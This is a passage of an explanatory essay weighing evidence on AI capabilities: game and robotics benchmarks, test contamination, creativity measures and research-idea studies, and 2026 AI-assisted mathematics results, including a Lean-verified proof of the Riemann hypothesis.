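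The difference between the two September scores comes from the *harness*, the software that shows the model each position, passes on its moves and manages the record of the game so far. A long game produces more text than a model can easily work with, so the harness has to shorten or drop some of it. ARC Prize's standard harness treats every developer's model alike, while the other let Astra use features that OpenAI had designed for managing its own models' records. A model that loses track of what it learned in the first hundred moves may have to discover the rules again, as would a person with no memory of the last ten minutes.

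The standard score is the right one for comparing Astra with other companies' models, but the higher score is more informative about what a machine can do. The record-keeping software is part of the machine, and people also use their own memories when they play. Firestone's distinction applies here, because the same network's scores differed by 37 points depending on the conditions. However, if OpenAI's engineers had adapted the record-keeping to games of this kind, some of the credit for coping with the unfamiliar would belong to them. ARC Prize does not claim that the result makes Astra an AGI.

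Playing an ARC-AGI-3 game takes the repeated attempts and revisions that Richardson and colleagues regard as the essence of intelligence. They also think that deciding which problems are worth working on is part of intelligence. ARC-AGI-3 does not test this, because the designers chose the goal that the player has to discover.

### Robots in homes

Robots have made slower progress than models that play games on a screen, and success rates in research papers are lower than the companies' videos might suggest. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, teams controlled a simulated two-armed robot to complete 50 household tasks, some of which took many minutes. The organisers provided 200 demonstrations of each task, in which a person steered the robot. The test used the same tasks, with only details such as the positions of objects changed. The winning team scored 26 per cent, including partial credit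 for unfinished tasks.

The company Physical Intelligence had more encouraging results in real homes, also in 2025. It trained a model called π0.5 on data from about 100 homes and other places, then had robots tidy kitchens and bedrooms in houses they had never entered. The more places the training data came from, the better the robots did in new ones. With data from all of them, the model did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes. These are the company's own tests, and tidying is a narrow range of work, but the results suggest that a new house, a clear case of distribution shift, becomes less of a problem as the training becomes more varied. Both results are about a year old and, given what happened with BabyVision, may no longer describe the best robots.

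Rodney Brooks expects hands to remain a problem for much longer. In his essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he criticises the hope that humanoid robots will learn manual skills by watching videos of people at work, because video does not record what the hands feel. Each human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and people depend on them more than they realise. A person with anaesthetised fingertips takes several times as long to pick up and light a match, although her eyes and muscles work as well as before. Brooks adds that machine learning succeeded with speech and pictures after engineers had spent decades developing ways to capture sound and light that suit human ears and eyes, and that nobody has done the equivalent for touch.

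Supporters of learned dexterity can reply that robots may need less touch than people do. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube. The hand practised only in simulation and tracked the cube with other sensors, not touch. It succeeded in 60 per cent of attempts when the cube needed a moderate number of turns and in 20 per cent when it was fully scrambled. Skilful handling is therefore possible without a sense of touch, but touch would probably make it more reliable. A robot could also collect its own data about touch by practising, if its hands had good enough sensors and could withstand the practice.

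Brooks describes an empirical gap that applies to today's robots and to one way of training them, and he says what would help to close it. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith make the much stronger claim that practical skill operates below the level of consciousness and that nobody could ever make suitable training data available. But instruments can record what people cannot describe, such as the pressure of a violinist's bow.

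### Leaked answers and faulty marking

High scores can mislead, just as low ones can. A model's training data may include the questions and answers from a published test. Developers also have good reason to tune their models to the tests that customers look at. Landgrebe and Smith cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects that became a standard test of programming. The top systems scored close to 80 per cent. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would no longer report results on the test. It had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed to solve and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, including automatic checks that rejected working solutions. It also found that models from several companies could reproduce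 some official solutions from memory, so the models had probably seen them in training.

Memorised solutions make models look better than they are, but checks that reject correct work make them look worse. About 82 problems are flawed, and a perfect programmer who failed all of them would score only about 84 per cent. The audit therefore shows that the test had become a poor measure of programming ability, but not that the models were worse at programming than their scores implied.

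Leaked answers may have raised models' scores on an older coding test. SWE-bench Pro includes private code that models could not have found on the internet, and leading models scored about 23 per cent on it when it came out, while similar models scored more than 70 per cent on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the newer problems are also longer and harder, so leaked answers explain only some of the difference, and nobody knows how much.

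Leaks are often hard to detect. In one study that Landgrebe and Smith describe, researchers hid a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and asked models to guess it. Even someone who knows the subject can't supply the exact wording of a wrong option without having seen the question before, but some commercial models did supply it. A review of 55 studies found no method that reliably detects leaks of every kind. Tuning can also raise scores without any leak. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. If twenty equally good versions enter, luck alone will make one look better than the rest.

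These problems hardly affect the failures in the experiments on basic skills, since a leak would have raised those models' scores. The rise in BabyVision scores is more open to suspicion. The questions have been public since January, their pictures came from the internet, and Chen and colleagues described a procedure for making more of the same kind, which they used to produce 1,400 training examples. A developer could do the same without training on the test itself. New questions that tested the same skills in a format the models had not been trained on would show whether their vision had improved or only their performance on BabyVision.

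Tuning is a less convincing explanation of the ARC-AGI-3 scores, because ARC Prize does not publish the games used for scoring. Developers can practise on its public games, but practice at working out new rules is close to the skill the test is meant to measure. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen is even less likely to have been trained on the test itself.

Landgrebe and Smith accept that a flawed test of programming cannot establish their impossibility claim, because a machine may have an ability that the test fails to measure. They also accept that models continue to improve, if more modestly, on tests that guard against leaks. They expect machines to fail on tests that developers cannot prepare for and that testers keep renewing, so steadily rising scores on such tests would count against their claim.

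## Controlled tests of creativity

Unlike a programming test, a request for a poem or a research idea has no right answer, so researchers who test creativity score how unusual the answers are, have experts rate them without knowing who or what produced them, or measure how much a large set of answers varies.

### Uses for a brick and lists of unrelated words

Most of these tests measure *divergent thinking*, the ability to come up with many different responses to an open question. In the Alternative Uses Task, people list uses for a common object such as a brick. Using it as a paperweight is a more creative answer than building a house with it. Raters usually score the answers by hand, so the results depend on their taste, and Guzik (2025) points out that many recent studies of AI did not train their raters properly. Longer lists are also more likely to include an unusual use. People have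 published many answers online, so a chatbot may simply repeat a good one from its training data.

The Divergent Association Task (DAT) is quicker and needs no raters. Test-takers try to name ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. A program then looks up an *embedding* for each word, which is a list of numbers calculated from the words that appear near it in a large collection of text. The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The score is 100 × (1 − the average similarity of all the pairs), so an average similarity of 0.2 gives a score of 80.

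People who do well on the DAT also tend to do well on the Alternative Uses Task and some kinds of problem solving, so psychologists accept it as a rough measure of human creativity. The same may not be true of machines. A program that picked words at random from a dictionary could score well, because nothing in the scoring requires the words to be good for anything. Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026), in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, used such a program to question whether the DAT is a valid test of LLMs. It measures novelty but leaves out usefulness. (Xie gives the example of an innovative chair that nobody can sit on.)

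### Average people and high scorers

The largest comparison so far, *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026), used the DAT to compare 100,000 English speakers, balanced by age and sex, with LLMs that each took the test 500 times. Gemini Pro did about as well as the average person, and GPT-4 did better. When the researchers raised GPT-4's *temperature*, a setting that makes a model choose less probable words more often, its average score rose to 85.6, higher than 72 per cent of people. If human scores follow a bell curve, that is about 0.6 standard deviations above the human average.

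Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues tested models released between January 2023 and June 2025. None beat the average of the top half of people, and the top tenth of people scored higher still. The researchers conclude that a gap persists between machines and the most creative people. However, they picked the top groups by their scores on this same test, so some people were in the top half partly through luck. On a bell curve, the top half averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation between two attempts at the test were 0.7, the same people would average only about 0.56 on a second attempt, roughly level with GPT-4 at its best. The top tenth would fall from about 1.75 to 1.2, still well ahead. A model's score would barely change, because it is an average over 500 attempts. The study is therefore good evidence that models were behind the top tenth but weak evidence that they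 were behind the top half.

The people in the top tenth are good at listing unrelated words, but the researchers did not check whether they did creative work such as writing novels or inventing. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues also compared GPT-4's haikus and film synopses with those people had published online. The human ones ranged more widely in meaning, though for haikus this may be partly because people strayed further from the traditional subject of nature. The researchers also cite a study in which stories by professional writers passed a test of creative writing three to ten times as often as stories by LLMs. That study is more relevant to the best human work, but it used older models.

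*Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, October 2026) compares the DAT scores of 35 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with those of 26,585 people, who averaged 80.9 with a standard deviation of 6.6. Larger models tended to do better, but the improvement slowed as size increased. The fitted curve peaks at about 100 billion weights and is three points lower at a trillion. This decline may not be real, because this type of curve always turns down somewhere and the sizes of the closed models are estimates.

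Zhuo and colleagues suggest that the slowdown is inherent in language models, but their figures indicate that how developers train a model may matter more than its size. The differences between developers were larger than the effect of size. Adjusted for size, Kimi's model scored nearly 14 points higher than Qwen's models, or about two human standard deviations.

Reviews of the field disagree about whether AI outperforms people. Huang, Liu and Yang (2026) report in *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* that LLMs beat the average person in most comparisons of divergent thinking. The effect sizes (Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between the averages in standard deviations) run from about 0.5 to 2.6. At 0.5, a model's average answer would beat about 69 per cent of people, and at 2.6 it would beat more than 99 per cent. But PsyPost's *Despite the hype, generative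 AI hasn't outshined humans in creative idea generation* describes a meta-analysis that found no such advantage across 115 effect sizes from 17 experiments published between January 2022 and January 2025. Some of those experiments compared AI with designers and other professionals, who are harder to beat than people recruited online.

Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025) warn that a single model's answers can vary so much that a small sample makes the model look far more or less creative than it is.

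### Cropley's ceiling

Average scores can rise as models improve, but David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation, claims to have found a limit that no LLM can exceed, even in principle. His employer, the University of South Australia (2025), announced that LLMs "will never rival" the most creative people.

His paper, *The Cat Sat on the xxx?*, starts from the standard definition of creativity, under which a creative product is both novel and effective. He scores each quality from 0 to 1 and multiplies them, so something useless scores zero however new it is. An LLM produces text by giving each possible next word a probability, *p*. After "The cat sat on the", it gives "mat" a high one. Cropley takes *p* as a measure of how effective a word is and 1 − *p* as a measure of how novel it is. Creativity is then

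*C* = *p*(1 − *p*) = 1/4 − (*p* − 1/2)².

A square is never negative, so *C* cannot be more than 0.25, and it reaches that value when *p* is one half. "Mat" scores 0.09 if its probability is 0.9, and "volcano" scores about 0.01 if its probability is 0.01. Cropley places 0.25 at the boundary between "little-c" creativity, the everyday kind, and the "Pro-c" creativity of professionals.

The algebra is correct, but the result depends on the assumption that novelty and effectiveness add up to 1. If they could vary separately, a word that scored 0.9 on both would have a creativity of 0.81. Good writing often contains words that hardly anyone would have predicted but that fit perfectly. Cropley's formula treats such a word as ineffective only because it was improbable.

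The formula would also impose the same limit on people. A reader can estimate how probable each word of a poem is from the words before it, whoever wrote the poem. If probability measures effectiveness, no word in Shakespeare scores more than 0.25 either. Cropley could judge the effectiveness of human writing differently, such as by asking readers, but then he should judge machine writing the same way.

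The result also changes with the unit of text. Suppose every word of a hundred-word poem had a probability of one half. Each word would score the maximum of 0.25, but the whole poem would have a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹ and would score almost zero.

The ceiling is even less plausible for systems that search, check and revise. Suppose a model has one chance in a thousand of writing a correct proof of a new theorem on any one attempt. A program that makes 5,000 attempts and checks each one has a better than 99 per cent chance of finding a correct proof. That proof is fully effective because it is correct. Its novelty by Cropley's measure is one minus the model's chance of writing it on a single attempt, or 0.999, and its creativity is therefore also 0.999.

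A defender could apply the formula to the whole system instead. The system finds a proof more than 99 per cent of the time, so its success is hardly novel and its score is again low. But by that reasoning, a mathematician would be uncreative if she reliably solved hard problems.

How much a search helps depends on how well its results are checked, and no program can reliably pick the best of 5,000 poems. This is a real difficulty for machine art, but it is unrelated to the 0.25 figure.

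### Research ideas before and after the work

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had experts judge the usefulness as well as the novelty of ideas on a large scale. They recruited 49 researchers in language technology to write one idea each, for $300 and the chance of a $1,000 bonus. The ideas had to concern new ways of prompting LLMs, on set topics such as safety or mathematics. A system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet read related papers, generated thousands of ideas on the same topics and ranked them. Another program then rewrote all the ideas in one style, and experts in a small trial could not tell which ideas came from people.

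In 298 blind reviews, 79 experts rated the machine's ideas as significantly more novel than the human ideas and perhaps slightly less feasible. The human writers had only ten days, and some may have saved their best ideas for their own work. Still, the result was strong evidence that a machine could write proposals that impressed experts.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then tested what the ideas were worth. They randomly assigned 43 of them to other researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each carrying one out and writing a short paper. They could change details of the experiments but not the central method. New reviewers, who did not know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews. The average ratings, on a scale of 1 to 10, were as follows:

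| Rating | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Machine ideas, before | Machine ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the machine's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four ratings, and the machine's lead disappeared. The human ideas finished slightly ahead, but the difference could easily be due to chance, since there were only 19 human ideas and 24 machine ideas. If each review is counted separately, the human lead is significant on every rating except novelty, but several reviews of the same project are not independent evidence.

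The reviewers' comments help explain the fall. Before the ideas were carried out, reviewers often assumed that a method would succeed. One wrote that a machine idea would make a solid paper if the experiments worked, but that this was hard to predict. Afterwards, they could see that some methods hardly improved on simple ones. The machine also tended to propose ambitious studies with native speakers or other experts. These studies made its ideas more exciting, but the researchers replaced them with cheaper automatic tests. They did this for six of the machine's ideas, and leaving those ideas out did not change the conclusions.

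For most of the ratings, the score an idea received before it was carried out poorly predicted its score afterwards. This is a problem for any test in which judges rate ideas on paper, including people's ideas. Such ratings measure how promising an idea looks, so a system that ranks thousands of its own ideas by how good they look will do well on them.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from mid-2024, so the results describe a model more than two years old, and they cover only one kind of research. Repeating the experiment with a newer model would be slow, because it needs dozens of researchers who can each spare a hundred hours. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) instead compares the whole range of ideas that LLMs produce with the range in published papers. A model might do badly on this comparison even if each of its ideas were good.

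### Many answers, few ideas

In the DAT study, 70 per cent of GPT-4's lists contained the word "microscope" and 60 per cent contained "elephant". More than 90 per cent of the lists from a later version, GPT-4-turbo, contained "ocean". The most common word in the human lists was "car", at 1.4 per cent. Someone who read one of GPT-4's lists might think it original, but probably would not after reading ten.

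Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found the same tendency in longer answers. They took 100 open-ended requests of the kind people send to chatbots and had more than 70 models answer each one 50 times. They measured similarity with embeddings of whole answers. In 79 per cent of cases, one model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two models from the same company both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

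Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that two answers can score as highly similar without expressing the same idea, because they share a topic, length and style. For example, one metaphor may compare time to a river and another to a thief. Pairs of answers with different ideas had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 per cent of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61 per cent of all pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. The raw figures therefore overstate the sameness, though some of it is real.

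Schaeffer and colleagues also had a model label the ideas directly. They collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 recent models, and 80.5 per cent of the answers compared it to a river. The comparison goes back at least to Heraclitus, and nobody knows how many people would make it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot study but suspected that most of those they received came from LLMs.

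Other tasks do have human comparisons. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compares five sets of human ideas with ideas from GPT-3 or GPT-4. The machine's ideas were less varied every time, by 0.38 to 5.54 standard deviations. In one of these sets, 42 students produced 774 ideas and GPT-3 alone produced 781. A single author will usually look repetitive beside 42 people with different lives and interests, so using many different models would be fairer, though Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that this would help less than one might hope. Using AI may also make people's ideas more alike. The meta-analysis *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) found that the ideas of people using AI varied less than those of people working without it (*g* = −0.86), but this result rests on only six comparisons.

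Predicting text does not in itself make a model repetitive. If 30 per cent of human metaphors about time mention a river, a model that predicted human writing perfectly would mention one equally often. Further training could make the model repetitive if developers reward it for answers that raters like. Suppose the river gets slightly higher ratings than any other image. The model will get the most reward by always choosing the river, even if many raters would prefer something different. Nakajima and colleagues suspect that such training makes models more appropriate but less creative. When they used a test that took appropriateness into account, smaller families of models often scored as the most creative. Researchers could test the suspicion by comparing the variety of a model's answers before and after this training.

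Users can also change the prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings, such as telling the model that it was a poet known for startling images. All five made the answers more varied, as measured by embeddings. The most effective ones reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent. But the number of distinct ideas did not clearly increase, so the models may have spread their answers more evenly over largely the same ideas.

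Si and colleagues had found more persistent repetition in 2024. They had their system generate 4,000 ideas on each topic, listed the titles of its earlier ideas in the prompt and told it not to repeat them. After they removed near-duplicates, only about 5 per cent remained, or 200 ideas per topic. Generating more ideas is therefore an inefficient way to get new ones, at least with that model.

These results suggest an empirical gap that better prompts narrow somewhat and different training might narrow further. Closing it would not necessarily make models original, because a model could match the variety of human ideas and still never produce an idea that no person had thought of.

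### What these tests can show about Boden's three kinds

These tests mostly concern combining ideas, the first of Boden's three kinds of creativity. A good metaphor or an unusual use for a brick joins two familiar ideas. The DAT tests only part of this ability, since test-takers must produce ideas that are far apart but don't have to connect them. LLMs now match or beat the average person on many tests of combining ideas, so Boden's 2009 judgement that this kind of creativity was the hardest for computers no longer holds.

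Si and colleagues' experiments are closer to exploring. Both the people and the machine had to come up with new methods that someone could try out within three months, on set topics and within an established style of research. The machine's proposals looked better than the experts' but turned out to be about as good or somewhat worse.

None of the tests could identify transformational creativity, which changes the rules of a field. The distance between words doesn't depend on whether anyone has changed a rule. Expert raters could notice a broken rule, but they judge by existing standards, which a transforming idea may change. If a panel of chemists had rated Kekulé's benzene ring on paper, they might have called it brilliant or absurd, but only years of further work could show whether it would open up a new area of chemistry. A hundred hours is enough to find out whether a prompting method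 works, but not to see whether it changes the field.

A low score would not show that machines cannot transform a field, either, because very few people ever do it and hardly anyone could do it on request. If the 100,000 people who took the DAT had spent the same few minutes trying to transform a science or an art, probably none of them would have succeeded.

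## Machine discoveries in mathematics and science, 2025–2026

Mathematicians keep lists of unsolved problems, and in 2026 AI systems solved many of them. These results avoid two weaknesses of creativity tests. A model cannot have memorised the answer to a question that nobody had answered, and a computer can check a proof, so no panel of raters has to judge the work.

### From May to October

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. For example, four points can form five such pairs if they are the corners of two equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős conjectured that the largest possible number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than *n*. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an LLM had resolved this conjecture. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, this was the first time an LLM had resolved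 even a somewhat famous problem.

In August Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that an unreleased version of Claude had improved an older result on a question related to the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The company had asked Claude to solve the hypothesis, and Claude made the improvement during its failed attempt. Claude offered to write a paper about the result and recommended that a human number theorist check the work. Two of the company's mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, examined it. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved".

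The next result concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, is to determine whether a smooth flow can ever break down. In September OpenAI announced that its AI agents had resolved a version in which an outside force pushes the fluid. The neuroscientist Tony Zador explains in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, according to the proof, the fluid's speed can then become infinite in a finite time. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* says that 10,000 AI systems worked in parallel, at a reported cost of $15 million. It describes the result as part of the Millennium problem, while Understanding AI counts the problem as solved. Two months later, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old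 maths mystery*, mathematicians thought the proof looked correct but had not fully vetted it.

Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted papers on related fluid equations the same day. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Buckmaster accused an OpenAI researcher of pressing him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked for Anthropic, and that the researcher called the allegation "false and inflammatory". On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's.

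OpenAI released several hundred more results on 6 October. The Next Web counts 722 manuscripts, and Understanding AI counts 706 significant results. Many came with proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Outside mathematicians have since checked or extended some of the results. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) lists several such efforts, including two independent extensions of OpenAI's bound on how much computation it takes to multiply large matrices. The release therefore contains real advances, but we can't tell how many from its size.

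### What the Riemann hypothesis says

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and Carl Friedrich Gauss found a formula that estimates how many there are up to any number *x*. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the formula gives about 78,627, an error of only 129 (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*). The Riemann hypothesis is about how large the formula's error can become.

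In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the *zeta function*, which for *s* greater than 1 is

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2*ˢ* + 1/3*ˢ* + 1/4*ˢ* + …

The function can also be written as a product with one factor for each prime, so facts about the function are facts about primes. Riemann extended it to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points whose real parts lie between 0 and 1. Riemann conjectured that these other zeros all have real part 1/2.

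Each of these zeros adds a kind of wave to the error in the prime count. If a zero has real part *b*, its wave grows roughly as fast as *x* to the power *b*, so if the hypothesis is true, no wave grows faster than about √*x*. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that the hypothesis would also keep the error below (√*x* × ln *x*)/(8π) for every *x* ≥ 2,657. For *x* = 1,000,000, this limit is about 550. A zero with a real part larger than ½ would eventually push the error over the limit.

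Before October nobody had ruled out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. OpenAI's release included a proof that none has a real part above 7/8, which is known as a *quasi-Riemann* result. It allows an error of roughly 10²¹ in the estimated number of primes up to 10²⁴, compared with about 10¹² under the full hypothesis. Even so, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that he had never expected to see quasi-Riemann proved in his lifetime. He called the full proof, which Alpöge announced six weeks later, "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

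Alpöge's proof also covers the *generalised* Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of related functions. These functions describe, for example, how many primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4.

### What Lean can and cannot check

On 20 November Alpöge posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. A Lean file states a theorem and its proof. A large part of the Lean software translates the proof into elementary steps, and a much smaller part, the *kernel*, then checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The kernel works by fixed rules, so it rejects faulty arguments from an LLM, even plausible ones.

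In Lean, an author who cannot yet prove a step can write "sorry" in its place and carry on. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) explains that Lean's statement of the Riemann hypothesis had "sorry" where its proof should be. Anyone checking a finished proof has to make sure no "sorry" or extra assumption remains.

Lean cannot check whether the theorem in a file is the one people care about. Someone could define "zeta function" in a way that made the hypothesis trivial, and Lean would still accept the proof. Mathematicians could rule this out because Alpöge did not write the statement himself. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes a project that had already added a formal statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. The statement is one line long, so a specialist can check it even though nobody can read the proof.

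Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had listed four questions to ask about any proof that someone claims to have verified in Lean. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* repeats them:

- Is the statement the right one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove exactly that statement?
- Does it exploit a fault in Lean?

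On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four questions in Alpöge's favour. Their joint statement, endorsed by the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, certified that "both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct". All 175,187 files compiled, and the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology documented the checks, which included rebuilding the proof on an isolated computer. The rebuilt file, of more than 61 billion bytes, matched the original exactly.

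The remaining worry was that the proof might have passed only because of a fault in Lean, so the communities also ran checkers written by other people in other programming languages. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of these, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, such a guarantee must itself depend on some assumption. A few more checks were still running on 22 November. Sutherland put the chance that something was wrong at "approximately zero".

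This kind of certainty used to take much longer. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a computer-assisted proof that equal spheres cannot be packed more densely than in the way greengrocers stack oranges. After four years, twelve referees were "99 per cent" sure the proof was right. Hales then started a project to check it by computer, which finished in 2014.

The Clay Institute has not accepted the Riemann proof. Its rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, so the delay does not suggest that it doubts the result.

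### What Alpöge and Claude each did

Almost everything known about the division of work comes from Alpöge's note. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar hypothesis in a simpler setting, where polynomials replace whole numbers and the problem reduces to counting the solutions of an equation.

Stepanov's method relies on repeated roots. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 roots, counting repeats. If someone can construct such a polynomial so that every solution of the equation is a root repeated ten times, the equation has at most 100 solutions. Calculus can identify a repeated root because the polynomial's derivative is also zero there. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so the method seemed not to apply to the original problem.

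Alpöge writes that he had found a "toy setting" in which two very different ideas, one of them new, worked together, and that he guided Claude to a similar situation in number theory. There they replaced repeated roots with a chain of *theta lifts*, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another with different symmetries. Each lift takes the place of one repetition. For a weighted count of the primes up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of √*X* lifts, or a thousand lifts for the primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this detail to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

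News reports divide the credit for this step differently. *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* credits Alpöge with the chain and Claude with its length. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) credits Claude with the chain, which it describes as the decisive creative leap. The note doesn't fully support either version, since Alpöge writes that the earlier ideas "led us" to the chain.

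Alpöge is clearer about the final stage, in which Claude "far outpaced me". He admits he has little mastery of the advanced theory of symmetrical functions that the proof needed. Where Claude was the expert, he paraphrased a machine-written summary that he warns "might make zero sense". Claude also compiled the note's timeline of the work, which began on 6 October and took about six weeks.

Lean can confirm the theorem but not this account of its discovery. Alpöge works for Anthropic and published his note the day after the company's stock market debut, though he calls the timing "horrible" and says the cynical explanation is false. By admitting how much he doesn't understand, he gives up credit he could have claimed, but crediting Claude also benefits his employer. The full record of the conversations would be much better evidence of who thought of what.

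Mathematicians have drawn opposite lessons from the note. Nestor Guillen of New York University told AFP that the exchanges it describes show AI working "more like a tool" and help to dispel the idea of a "machine god". In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) believes people will remember this as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in arguably their most difficult mental activity. He compares it to Move 37, which DeepMind's AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and which experts at first took for a mistake.

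Claude worked on the same problem in August and did not solve it, whereas in the autumn it had Alpöge to suggest analogies and choose a direction. This suggests his contribution mattered, but he may also have used a better version of Claude, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference was due to him.

### Why nobody understood the proof

Alpöge had a computer write the argument out in ordinary mathematical prose and got more than 250,000 pages. At 50 pages a day, reading it all would take almost 14 years. He looked at the first theorem, which was that any number other than 1/2 is either greater or less than 1/2. He decided to publish only the Lean code.

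Length only partly explains why nobody understood the proof. Formal proofs are always longer than human ones because they spell out steps that any mathematician would skip. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) explains that the ratio of the two lengths is called the *de Bruijn factor*. Also in November, Claude finished a Lean version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which came to about 14 million lines. Specialists already understood that theorem because Andrew Wiles and others had explained their ideas on paper decades earlier. For the Riemann hypothesis, the formal version came first, and the person who knew the argument best had not mastered large parts of it.

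Others began to shorten and translate the proof within days. By 29 November, Datta reports, one team had compressed it to about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original. In Zagreb, mathematicians led by Siniša Slijepčević used their own AI system to turn the code into an article that people can read, according to srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*.

MeteoWeb describes a six-page note that Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, released on 2 December. It concerns a weighted sum over primes, sampled only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. Holtz shows that if this sum never grows faster than a certain rate, the Riemann hypothesis is true, because a single zero in the wrong place would make the sum swing above the limit. She relies on the Lean proof for the hardest part of the argument, which is showing that the sum stays below that limit. She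 wrote the note with help from ChatGPT.

These efforts suggest that the proof was hard to understand partly because it was new and untidy. Alpöge expected short versions to follow fairly quickly. If mathematicians can eventually teach the central inequality in a graduate course, nothing about the proof was beyond human minds. If every short version still depends on a long calculation that only a computer can follow, they will know that the hypothesis is true but not be able to fully explain why.

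### What people had expected

In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis because they are fairly sure that solving one would take either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. In October, according to Zador, Tao said that the Riemann hypothesis was still out of reach of current AI systems. He thought people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. Alpöge's proof appeared five weeks later, and by Alpöge's timeline, he and Claude had already begun when Tao spoke.

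Forecasters were also surprised. Superforecasters, people with exceptionally good forecasting records, gave a 10 per cent probability that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. Events with that probability should happen one time in ten, so this case alone does not show that they were badly calibrated. But prediction markets also gave low odds, and Brian Conrey, a leading specialist on the hypothesis, said that he "did not see this coming at all". Several errors in the same direction are better evidence that informed people were underestimating the speed of progress, at least in mathematics.

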